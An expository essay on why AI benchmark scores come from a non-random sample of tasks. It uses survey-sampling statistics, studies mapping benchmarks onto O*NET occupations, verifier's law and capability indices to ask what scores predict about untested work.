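# AI Benchmarks as a Non-Random Sample of Tasks

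## What a benchmark score estimates

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for grading them, which researchers use to compare AI models. A model attempts each task, a grader marks each attempt, and the model's score is the average mark. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and many readers take them as evidence of what the model can do more generally.

That reading extends the score to tasks outside the benchmark, and the tasks in the benchmark are an unusual selection. Benchmark designers favour work that they can write down as text, that a model can finish quickly, and that a program or an answer key can grade cheaply. Plenty of human work has none of those features, such as finding the leak behind a wall or keeping a project on course for half a year. Every benchmark result therefore raises a sampling question, much like a pollster's, about whether success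 on the chosen tasks supports a prediction about untested ones.

### From graded items to a score

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that a community of researchers adopts as a shared framework for comparing methods. The metric condenses individual successes and failures into a single number. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study of what conclusions such numbers can support, adds a public leaderboard that ranks the models to this definition. One of its examples is MNIST, in which a model identifies handwritten digits in small grey images. The best methods now get about 99.87% right, and researchers regard the benchmark as essentially solved.

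A single graded question is an item. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives the item "1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ?", where the answer 21 earns an error of 0 and any other answer an error of 1. The test score averages the errors over all items. Counting successes instead of errors, the score on n items is

score = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n,

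where y is 1 for an item the model solves and 0 for an item it fails. As a record of what happened on those n items, the number needs no theory at all. It becomes an estimate once someone uses it to predict performance elsewhere, and then there has to be a second quantity for it to estimate. That quantity is average success over a whole population of tasks:

level = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …,

where p is the model's chance of success on a task, w is the weight that the task deserves for the question at hand, and the weights add up to 1.

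Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together are enough to connect a benchmark score to the population average. The items must be independent of the model, so that it hasn't been trained on them, they must be independent draws from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. Under these conditions, the law of large numbers implies that the score approaches the population average as n grows. They add that weaker versions are sometimes enough, but nobody can directly test the assumption about the draws. The way benchmarks are made also puts this assumption most in doubt, since, as Freiesleben remarks, researchers often select data because it is available, not because it is representative.

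### A poll at the swimming pool

Suppose a town council wants to know what share of the town's 10,000 adults can swim, and it surveys people at the public pool. The 10,000 adults are the *target population*, the full set the council wants to draw a conclusion about. Each adult has an *inclusion probability*, the chance of ending up in the sample, which is zero for anyone who never goes to the pool. If 6,000 adults visit the pool and 4,000 never do, the poll's *coverage*, meaning the share of the target population that belongs to kinds of people present in the sample, is 60%.

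Suppose also that 90% of the visitors can swim and 40% of the others can. The true share is 70% (5,400 plus 1,600 out of 10,000), but the survey at the pool gives about 90%. The 20-point gap is *selection bias*, the error that arises when inclusion in the sample is related to what the sample is meant to measure. Asking three times as many people at the pool would not shrink the gap; it would only give the council a more precise figure for pool visitors.

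Survey statistics has a simple expression for the size of this error, which holds closely in large samples:

bias = covariance of inclusion probability and outcome / average inclusion probability.

If every visitor has the same inclusion probability q, the covariance in the example is 0.12q and the average inclusion probability is 0.6q, so their ratio is the same 20 points. The expression also shows why a convenience sample, which takes whoever is easiest to reach, is sometimes accurate. If the council had asked about left-handedness, the covariance would probably have been close to zero and the estimate accurate. But the council couldn't confirm this from the survey responses alone, because it would need to know something about the people who stay away.

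Drawing 400 names by lot from the town register removes that need. Everyone on the register has the same chance of selection, so the covariance is zero by construction, however swimming relates to pool visits. Only chance error remains, and the council can calculate it. For a share of 70%, it is about 4.5 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. A random sample supports a general statement because the method of drawing guarantees the link between sample and population, whereas with a convenience sample somebody has to argue for that link separately.

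The pool data still limit what the town's share of swimmers can be. It must lie between 54%, if none of the 4,000 absentees can swim, and 94%, if all of them can. In general, with coverage c and a success rate s on the covered part, the population average lies between cs and cs + (1 − c). The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks. If a model scored 100% on task types that made up a fifth of the target population, its success rate over the whole population could be anything from 20% to 100%. Any narrower prediction requires an assumption about the tasks outside the sample.

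### A register of tasks

Drawing a random sample of tasks requires a list of all tasks, and nobody keeps one. For paid work in the United States, a rough substitute is the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a public database of occupations sponsored by the federal government. It lists 1,016 occupational titles and has detailed data on 923 of them. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, its staff gather the data through continuing surveys of workers in each occupation, and in some cases they also ask occupation experts. O*NET describes the tasks in each occupation in short statements. It groups these statements under about 2,000 detailed work activities, the detailed activities under 325 intermediate ones, and those under 41 general ones.

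The current release, O*NET 31.0, contains 18,838 task statements, along with ratings of how important, relevant and frequent the tasks are. A researcher can use these to sort benchmark items by work activity and see which activities have no items. The database is limited as a register of tasks because its statements are one-line descriptions, not assignments that someone could hand to a model. It also covers only occupations in the US economy, so it leaves out tasks such as cooking for one's own children.

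### New items, similar tasks and different task types

A prediction from a benchmark score requires more assumptions the further it extends beyond the questions tested. The closest case is predicting performance on other questions that the same procedure could have produced. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) work out the statistics for this case in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST. They distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions.

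NIST's *New Report*, the agency's announcement of the work, estimates language models' accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The margins of error are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy because they account for chance in which questions were included. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. However, the calculation treats the existing questions as draws from the larger universe, so it cannot detect whether a kind of question is missing from the set.

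Models can score lower even on new items meant to match the old ones. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that models sort into 1,000 classes. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it by imitating the original way of collecting pictures. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. Recht's group blamed subtle differences in how the pictures had been gathered. They doubted that the drop came from researchers tuning their models to the old test set over the years, because the gap was smaller for newer and more accurate models.

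A broader kind of prediction uses results on one benchmark to predict results on another with a related problem but different data. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this extrapolation, and they require evidence that performance stays stable across the related problems. They find that it often does not in image classification, where success rates drop sharply after even small changes to the pictures.

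The longest extrapolation from a benchmark score is to a different task type, meaning a group of tasks that share stated features such as medium, length, clarity of specification or way of grading. An example is using scores on short exam questions with an answer key to predict how a model would do on months of work under a vague brief. More exam questions bear on this only indirectly, since they all have the features that the target lacks. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a related step, from a set of benchmarks to a task in the abstract, such as image classification in general, and they think it depends mostly on conceptual argument. Predicting across task types requires more than conceptual argument, because someone could in principle measure how the model does on the vague brief.

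### Level and ranking

A prediction can also be about either the *level*, which is how often a model succeeds, or the *ranking*, which is which model succeeds more often. Suppose that models A and B score 90% and 80% on a benchmark, then 50% and 40% on some other kind of work. The ranking has carried over, but the level has not. If they instead score 81% and 80% on the benchmark, then 80% and 81% on the other work, the levels barely change but the ranking reverses.

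In the ImageNet studies, model rankings held up far better than score levels. Scores fell on Recht's new pictures, but the order of the models stayed intact. In another 2019 experiment that Freiesleben and Zezulka cite, Kornblith and colleagues evaluated 16 ImageNet models on other image-classification tasks and found almost the same order. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore advise caution about score levels but defend ImageNet as a guide to rankings. These studies are good evidence about image classification, but they provide little evidence about whether rankings would survive a change of task type, since they tested no other type.

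A company can choose between two models for the same job using only their ranking. It needs to know a model's level of performance to decide whether to let the model do the job unsupervised. Forecasting how much work AI will take over also requires knowing the level of performance.

### From psychology experiments to AI benchmarks

Psychologists met the same difficulty long before AI benchmarks existed. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, pointed out that the usual validity of a test lets us predict only where a person will stand relative to other people on a new test. Predicting the person's absolute score requires a proper sample of the situations.

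Egon Brunswik accused his fellow psychologists of a double standard because they took care to recruit many subjects but tested them in only a handful of situations. His examples come from research on whether people can judge intelligence or personality from appearance. In one study, 274 judges assessed 12 children, and in another, 323 judges watched films of 15 students. In the most extreme case, a newspaper reported that a large crowd had failed to tell which of two people on a stage was a railroad president and which was a criminal, and one psychologist cited the story as proof that such judgments are futile in general.

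Small samples of situations could also mislead in the other direction. H. L. Hollingworth had reported a correlation of .51 between measured intelligence and the pooled judgments of judges who looked at 20 photographs. Brunswik used 46 photographs and got correlations between zero and .1. The judges differed too, so the photographs may not explain all of the difference, but Brunswik looked to them first because he suspected that people resemble one another more than situations do. His remedy, *representative design*, was to sample situations from the subject's normal surroundings, as researchers sample subjects from a population. He admitted that this would be very difficult in practice.

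In AI evaluation, the models correspond to Brunswik's judges and the tasks to the photographs. Raji and colleagues made a similar criticism of machine learning in 2021. The title of their paper comes from a *Sesame Street* picture book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. He walks through arbitrary rooms, including one just for carrots, and then reaches a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They argue that benchmarks of "general" ability are built in the same way, from "samples of convenience".

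Raji and colleagues' best evidence concerns GLUE, a suite of tests for general language understanding. Its makers collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of their colleagues, then filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing problems and awkward formats, until eight or nine tasks remained. In each task, the model had to classify a sentence or a pair of sentences. Good results showed that a model could perform across those tasks, but Raji and colleagues deny that this amounts to understanding language in general.

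Brunswik wanted a better sample, but Raji's group doubts that any dataset could represent general ability, and says that adding rooms to the museum will not help. They would keep benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks and study broader abilities by other means, such as audits and error analysis. The museum comparison alone does not justify their doubt, since a poll of 400 adults also leaves out nearly everyone in town and still works. Their stronger argument is that there is no register of the tasks that make up "language understanding", so there is nothing to draw a sample from.

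Collections of benchmarks have since grown. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes an index that combines 39 of them in its post *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Researchers disagree about whether many convenience samples together support better inferences about untested tasks than one does. There are four main views on this inference, and a researcher may hold several of them or hesitate between them. The Epoch post reports that a single dimension accounts for much of the variation in scores, and offers a little evidence that developers produce this pattern by working on many separate abilities at once.

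One view is that models have a general capability, which appears in the scores as a general factor and carries over to untested tasks. A more cautious view, rooted in validity theory (the study of what can be concluded from a test score), is that a score is evidence only about tasks like those in the test. Others accept that the sample is biased and hope to correct it statistically, for instance by reweighting tasks until the mix matches the target population. Some would rather draw a new sample from the work that people actually do.

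## How tasks are chosen for benchmarks, and which kinds are left out

Benchmark designers keep tasks that meet a set of practical requirements, and each requirement excludes some kinds of work more than others. Together, they leave much ordinary work with almost no chance of being included.

### A workplace dispute as a benchmark task

Suppose a manufacturer's sales department has promised a customer delivery by the end of the month, the production department refuses to rearrange its schedule, and an operations manager has to settle the dispute. To turn this into a benchmark task, a designer first has to describe it in text. The two positions fit on a page, but the description loses most of the unwritten information the manager also relies on, such as the production head's tone of voice or the memory of a similar quarrel last year.

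The task also has to be self-contained, so that every model starts from the same point with the same information. A real manager would call the customer and talk to each side in private, and would learn different things depending on the questions. The designer therefore has to invent a fixed file of facts, or get people or software to play the other parts. According to *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on training models to operate a computer through its screen, an automatically graded task needs a fixed starting state, a reference finishing state, and a program that returns 0 for the start and 1 for the finish. Restoring the starting state is easier for a folder of files, which can be reset in a second, than for a task involving two department heads, who would remember the previous attempt.

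Long tasks are also hard to include. Reaching a settlement might take three weeks of meetings, but a benchmark designer wants each attempt to end in minutes or hours. The designer can instead test a single step, such as drafting the first proposal.

The need to grade solutions then rules out most of the remaining tasks. The AI researcher Jason Wei writes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that a solution is easy to check when everyone agrees on what a good one is, a grader can check one in seconds and many at once, and the result closely tracks the solution's quality. He says virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet these conditions. The dispute between sales and production meets none of them. The two departments disagree about what a good outcome would be, and nobody can tell for months whether the settlement has held. Even a good settlement might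 collapse for an unrelated reason, such as the customer going bankrupt. A program could check whether both department heads signed an agreement, but it would also pass a bad agreement that one of them signed under pressure.

Even if a designer solved the grading problem, the test would be expensive to run. Testing ten models on this one dispute, five times each, in three-hour sessions with two people playing the department heads, would take 300 hours of paid time. Such costs influence which tests people use. In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, a study from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Hudson (2026) includes the recurring expense of testing many models among the reasons for a bank to reuse public benchmarks instead of building its own.

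Designers also want tasks that current models sometimes fail. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, is an extreme case. Hudson describes it as made up of questions that every model tested at its release had failed. A model can probably already write a fair summary of both positions in the dispute, so a designer looking for a hard test would leave the summary out, even though it is the easiest part to grade.

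Finally, a benchmark has to separate the models. A task that every model solves, or that every model fails, adds the same amount to each score and cannot affect the ranking. Hudson builds this requirement into a formula for how much each benchmark should count when ranking models:

weight = spread among the top ten recent scores × share of recent models with a score × recency of those models,

with each factor scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of only 0.054, although it separates the leading models well. Hudson acknowledges that a specialised test of regulatory compliance would lose weight in this way because few developers report results on it. A dispute test would probably do badly on every factor, since human graders might differ more about the settlements than the models did.

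### Mapping agent benchmarks onto American jobs

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of which tasks get through these filters. It covers 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in total. In an agent benchmark, a model acts step by step in an interactive environment such as a web browser. To be included, a benchmark had to have at least some tasks that resemble real work. The 43 include GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which take tasks from paid work.

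Wang and colleagues compared the tasks with all 1,016 occupations in O*NET, using two classifications from the database. One sorts work into 23 job families, such as legal or management occupations, and the other into 41 general work activities, which they call skills. They gave the language model GPT-5 the text of each task and the list of categories, and asked it to name every category that applied. They then used employment and salary figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to compare the mix of tasks with the mix of jobs.

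GPT-5 mapped 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. Wang and colleagues selected these by adding tasks from each benchmark in batches of five until new batches contributed few new categories. This reduced the share of three large benchmarks (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) from 68% of the full collection to about 14% of the mapped tasks. The results therefore describe the variety of benchmarks better than they describe the full collection of tasks.

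The paper gives two accounts of the manual check on this mapping. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 examples and agreed with the model on 90.9% of job-family mappings and 89.3% of skill mappings. In the appendix, three annotators reviewed 20 examples from each benchmark and agreed with the model on 92% and 93%, respectively. Many of the disagreements came from vague tasks, such as "Build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media work or to computing. An error rate near one in ten is tolerable for large differences between job families, but it makes very small shares unreliable.

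The largest difference concerns computing. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 7.6% of US employment, yet they dominate the benchmark tasks. Physical work can't explain the whole imbalance, because some neglected job families also do most of their work on computers. Wang and colleagues had another language model label each O*NET task as digital or physical, and compared the digital share of each job family with its share of benchmark examples:

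| Job family | Digital share of the work | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

Benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. Their tasks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when Wang and colleagues weight each occupation by how important the skill is to it. (These add up to 5.5%, although the paper gives the total as less than 5%.) Benchmarks give very little attention to interacting with other people, which is part of most jobs.

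Wang and colleagues attribute the concentration of benchmarks on computing to "methodological convenience", meaning that designers prefer work with clear written instructions and easily checked results. Their data fit this explanation but do not test it against others. Designers also tend to know programming better than law, and Wang and colleagues note that better software skills could speed up work in many other fields. Either reason would lead designers to favor computing even if all work were equally easy to grade.

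### Touching a category and sampling it well

Wang and colleagues report that the 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of job families (13 of 23) and 85.4% of skills (35 of 41). This is a looser measure than the share of the target population covered, because a whole category counts as covered once a single task maps to it, regardless of how much work the category contains or how little of that work the task resembles.

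Legal work makes up 0.3% of the paper's 19,179 examples, or about 58. The total presumably counts some tasks more than once because a task can belong to several job families. If the legal examples were a random sample of legal tasks, a success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Benchmark designers did not choose them at random, so the real uncertainty is larger. If GPT-5 misclassified a few dozen examples, correcting them could also double the legal share or nearly eliminate it.

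Wang and colleagues distinguish a task's relevance to a kind of work from how well it represents that work, and they note that many benchmark tasks are simplified by leaving out context or procedure. In their sample, 27.0% of tasks require only one skill, and only 8.5% span more than three job families. The dispute between sales and production could have a counterpart in Sotopia, one of the 43 benchmarks, which tests social intelligence by having a model play a character with a goal. A negotiation between two invented characters would fall under the category of resolving conflicts, but it would not sample a dispute between people who have to keep working together afterwards.

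The mapping also understates coverage because it leaves out traditional benchmarks, in which a model gives a single answer. Wang and colleagues say that many neglected fields already have plenty of tests for small component tasks. Their samples of physical work are small because many robot benchmarks specify the goal with an image, and the mapping can only start from text.

### Work activities without a public benchmark

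Hudson's study includes ordinary question-and-answer tests as well as agent benchmarks. Hudson assigned 452 benchmarks that had publicly reported scores as of June 2026 to the same 41 O*NET work activities. Only 24 of the activities had any benchmarks.

Hudson describes the other 17 activities as physical and managerial. Five are physical, such as operating vehicles and repairing machinery. Twelve are managerial or interpersonal, such as coaching, staffing, scheduling, coordinating other people's work, and "Resolving Conflicts and Negotiating with Others", which covers the dispute between sales and production. For a bank, which has few machines to repair but many people to manage, the gap is mostly in this second group.

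The number of benchmarks varies widely even among the 24 activities that have any. Hudson assigns 328 benchmarks to processing information and 303 to making decisions and solving problems, with many counted under both, but only one to controlling machines and processes. Some of the larger counts also include benchmarks that are only loosely related to the activity. The 107 benchmarks for "Inspecting Equipment, Structures, or Materials" include tests of reading charts and solving maths problems with diagrams. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, counts toward "Assisting and Caring for Others". A high MMLU score might show that a model knows some medicine, but it is poor evidence that the model can look after a patient.

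Hudson's 24 activities and the 35 that Wang and colleagues count come from the same list, but the two studies matched benchmarks to it differently. Hudson assigned whole benchmarks by hand, judging what each mainly exercises, and used only those listed by one website, LLM Stats. Hudson calls the result a candidate mapping that nobody has validated. Wang and colleagues had a language model assign individual tasks, each of which could fall into several categories, and included tests of social and physical activity. The number of untested activities is therefore uncertain, but both studies find heavy testing of information work and little testing of work with other people.

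### Why checkable tasks are also easier to train on

Leaving out a kind of work biases a benchmark score only if models do better or worse on that work than on the tasks included. There is reason to expect such a difference, because developers train language models partly through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, computer code, formal logic, factual questions and games as the areas where this method works. Benchmark designers favour several of the same areas because a program can check the results.

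Training tasks and benchmark tasks need almost the same parts. The starting state, finishing state and checking program that *UI-Mate* requires for a training task would also make a usable benchmark task. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, posted in December 2025, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy called benchmarks "almost by construction verifiable environments" and said that laboratories end up building training environments close to them. A developer can do this without training on any benchmark question, so a search for leaked answers would find nothing wrong. The model's benchmark score would still rise faster than its success at other kinds of work.

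Wei's general claim, which he calls verifier's law, is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He adds a fifth condition to the four above, that a grader can rank solutions by quality instead of only passing or failing them. He explains the law by the amount of feedback a model gets. A quick, accurate check lets a model make many attempts and learn from each, whereas finding out whether a new diet benefits people in general might take years. He expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much stronger at verifiable tasks than at others.

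Favoring tasks that are easy to check can raise a benchmark score above a model's true success rate. Suppose half of the target population is easy to check, and a model succeeds at 80% of those tasks and 40% of the rest. Its success rate across the whole population is 60%. If designers are nine times as likely to include an easy-to-check task as any other, such tasks make up 90% of the benchmark and the expected score is 76%, a selection bias of 16 percentage points.

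Preferring hard tasks biases scores in the opposite direction. If the designer also discards most of the tasks that current models solve, the same model might score 20% when its true level is 60%. A new benchmark can therefore understate what a model can do across the target population, and an old one can overstate it once developers have trained on similar tasks. A rising score partly reflects this shift from understating to overstating.

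Wei's main evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have so far solved them. The lack of a comparison group weakens this evidence. Progress on tasks that are hard to verify is also hard to see, and hardly anyone publishes benchmarks of them. The law's term "proportional" is also more precise than the evidence allows, because Wei measures neither ease of training nor verifiability.

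Wang and colleagues make a partial comparison using records of agents working on the 43 benchmarks. Agents did best at self-contained mental work and producing output, and struggled to coordinate with others, as Wei would predict. But they also struggled to find and retrieve information, even though getting information is one of the two activities that benchmarks test most, so heavy testing of an activity evidently doesn't guarantee that models become good at it.

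A task's verifiability can also change. Wei observes that someone can do the hard part of checking in advance, for instance by writing an answer key or a thorough set of software tests. *RLPR* (2025) removes the separate checking program and bases the training reward on the probability that the model itself assigns to a reference answer. This extends the method to general subjects where no reliable checker exists, but it still requires a reference answer, and nobody has one for the dispute between sales and production. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of training methods, warns that verifiable rewards usually capture "only a narrow notion of quality".

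### Whether training on checkable tasks helps with others

The argument assumes that training on checkable tasks mostly improves performance on checkable tasks. If the gains spread widely to other tasks, the gap between tested and untested work would be smaller. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model without conversational training, on 5,000 prompts each. They used the same learning algorithm for every copy but varied the source of the prompts and the kind of reward.

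One copy was trained on competition mathematics, with a program checking its final answers. Another was trained on open-ended conversation, where no reference answer exists. Its reward came from a *reward model*, a second AI system trained on human preferences to score whole replies. Yin and colleagues also tested General-Reasoner-4B, a 2025 model that Ma and colleagues trained on 230,000 questions with checkable answers, mostly from science and technical subjects. The tests covered mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval), science (GPQA-Diamond) and open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard). All scores are percentages. For open-ended requests, the score is how often a judge preferred the model's reply to a reference model's.

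| Model or training | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA-Diamond | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics with a checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| General-Reasoner-4B | 77.0 | 85.4 | 50.0 | 30.3 | 65.0 |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics clearly helped with other kinds of task. The model's programming score rose by 24 points although its practice problems contained almost no programming, and its results on open-ended requests improved even more. On MATH500, at least, most of the gain came from fewer reasoning errors rather than from learning the expected answer format. Before training, only a small share of the model's answers had correct reasoning but bad formatting. Exposure to conversation was not enough by itself, because a copy trained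 to imitate 5,000 example conversations did worse on both open-ended tests than the model before training.

Mathematics training left the GPQA-Diamond score unchanged, and its benefit on open-ended requests levelled off. General-Reasoner-4B was trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts, from a wider range of subjects, but scored less than one point higher on either open-ended test. Training on conversation, with rewards from the reward model, produced much higher scores. Yin and colleagues found the same asymmetry with other model sizes and reward models.

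The conversation results are also evidence against a strict reading of verifier's law. A model improved a great deal on tasks without a checkable answer, and it nearly matched the mathematics-trained copy at mathematics. A learned judge can evidently replace a checker when people can tell whether a reply is good by reading it. People can't judge the settlement between sales and production this way, because its quality depends on what the two departments do over the following months.

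The experiment supports transfer among several kinds of written task, in models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Even the open-ended tests consist of single written replies that another language model graded, so they have passed most of the filters that exclude the dispute. A similar experiment on long or interpersonal work would need a way to score that work before and after training, which benchmark designers lack.

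## The view that a general capability carries over to untested tasks

Someone can accept that benchmark tasks are an unusual selection and still trust them as a guide to other work. Suppose a school wants to know which of its students would do well in economics, which it doesn't teach. It has marks in algebra, French and history, which are not a random sample of everything a person could study. But if students who do well in one of them usually do well in the other two, the school can reasonably predict that the same students would do well in economics. Marks in a fourth and fifth subject would improve the prediction by averaging out each student's particular talents. It would matter little which subjects these were, as long as they varied.

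The same reasoning applies to AI models if one ability drives success on most tasks. Any varied set of tasks then measures that ability, and a model with more of it should do better on untested tasks. Comparing models would not require a representative sample, because choosing tasks that are easier or harder than ordinary work would raise or lower every model's score without changing their ranking.

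### Capability, difficulty and slope

Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes its formula for this idea from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In its basic form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the task's difficulty and a is a slope. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the formula to whole benchmarks, so that it gives a model's average score instead of its chance on one question. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI compares the two numbers to chess ratings, which can put players and puzzles on one scale.

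How steeply a benchmark score rises with capability depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them, whereas the score climbs gradually if they range from easy to very hard.

The scale is arbitrary, since adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty would change no prediction. Ho and colleagues fix it by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77, its o1 has 2.28 and its GPT-5 has 2.65, the last two at their high reasoning settings.

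Now suppose that somebody releases a benchmark of insurance claims that none of the three has attempted. If its difficulty is 2.0 and its slope is 3, then a(C − D) for GPT-5 is 3 × 0.65 = 1.95, and the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.95)), or 88%. Other guesses about the benchmark give very different scores:

| Assumed difficulty | Assumed slope | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3 | 33% | 70% | 88% |
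| 2.0 | 1 | 44% | 57% | 66% |
| 3.3 | 3 | 1% | 4% | 12% |

The three capability values don't show which row applies. But the models rank in the same order in every row, because the formula gives a more capable model a higher score whenever the slope is positive.

A few results on the new benchmark would be enough to estimate its slope and difficulty. If GPT-4o scored 33% and o1 scored 70%, the logarithms of their odds of success would be −0.71 and 0.85. Dividing the difference of 1.56 by the capability gap of 0.51 gives a slope of about 3. The difficulty is then about 2.0, and the prediction for GPT-5 is again 88%. But getting these results requires someone to write the tasks, run two models on them and grade the answers, which designers find hard to do for work such as the dispute between sales and production.

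Another way to estimate the difficulty of untested work is by how long it takes a person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The method relied on human times for 170 tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) objects that the method ties each benchmark to a separate study of human workers, which makes it hard to apply calibrated difficulties to tasks in another format or field.

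### How closely benchmark scores agree

The formula assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's general capability. Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for evidence of this in *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models*, drawing on research on human intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac found the same pattern among 591 language models, with a mean correlation of 0.73 between tests. The models they studied predate the systems that reason at length before answering.

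A correlation of that size shows why several benchmarks can be a better guide than one. If every pair of tests correlates at r, and a new test correlates at r with each of the old ones, then the average of k old tests correlates with the new one at

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r).

If every pair of tests correlates at 0.73, the average of ten tests correlates with a new one at 0.84. Adding more tests barely raises this figure, because it cannot exceed √0.73, or about 0.85. This is a good statistical reason to think that many convenience samples together support better inferences than a single one. However, it assumes that the new test correlates with the old ones as strongly as they correlate with one another, which people dispute for kinds of work that no benchmark contains.

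Newer scores show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. Every benchmark correlated with this factor at more than 0.76.

Epoch AI checked whether the agreement extends across subjects. It sorted benchmarks (15, according to its summary, *benchmark scores are well correlated*) by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and calculated how closely each pair's rankings of models matched. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If scores follow a bell curve, two models keep their order on a second benchmark about 80% of the time within a category and 75% across categories, compared with 50% by chance.

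The correlations fall only slightly across categories, which gives the general-capability view some support. But some of them rest on as few as five shared models, and two unrelated rankings of five models correlate at 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. Epoch AI also warns that models released years apart fall in a similar order on almost any test, which inflates some of the correlations. And all the categories cover work that designers can put in a file and grade, so mathematics and coding are much closer to each other than either is to managing people.

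Haznitrama and colleagues found a possible exception even within that range. They adapted three psychological tests for AI models and ran ten models on them. The combined results correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. But scores on one part, in which the model completes a pattern shown as an image, correlated with that average at only 0.09. With at most ten models, the true correlation could be as high as 0.6. If the true correlation is near zero, so is the slope for such puzzles, and general capability would not help even to rank models on them.

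### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the capability formula to give each model a single score. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index has grown from 39 benchmarks in its early version to 59, and covers 264 models. Some scores come from Epoch's own tests, and others from outside leaderboards or developers' reports. Epoch rescales each benchmark so that random guessing earns zero, and uses each model's best result across settings. It drops any model with fewer than four scores, then estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together. Finally, it sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

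The collection now includes some paid work, through GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, but it still has large gaps. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* notes that the collection contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 to build a separate index for that field.

Ho and colleagues tested how well the single number predicts scores, using an earlier collection of 1,324 scores that covered about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which hides a tenth of the scores at a time and predicts them from the rest. They report that the predictions accounted for 86% of the variation in the actual scores (an R² of 0.86), with a typical miss of about ten percentage points (a mean squared error of 0.0098).

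That is impressive for a formula with one number per model. But each prediction also needs the benchmark's difficulty and slope, which come from other models' scores on the same benchmark. The test therefore shows that Epoch can fill in missing scores on a benchmark other models have already taken, but not that it could predict scores on a benchmark with no results yet.

Difficulty is also hardest to estimate for new benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them, where the curve is flat and very different difficulties produce nearly the same score. For this reason, Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

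In a separate test, they used their capability values to predict METR's time horizons, which were not among the 38 benchmarks. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest, where the R² was 0.85. As the school example would suggest, the varied set of benchmarks predicted better than a typical single benchmark, with the median R² at 0.62 among the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. Converting capability values to time horizons still required data from models that METR had already tested, and METR's tasks are mostly software work, which the benchmarks cover heavily.

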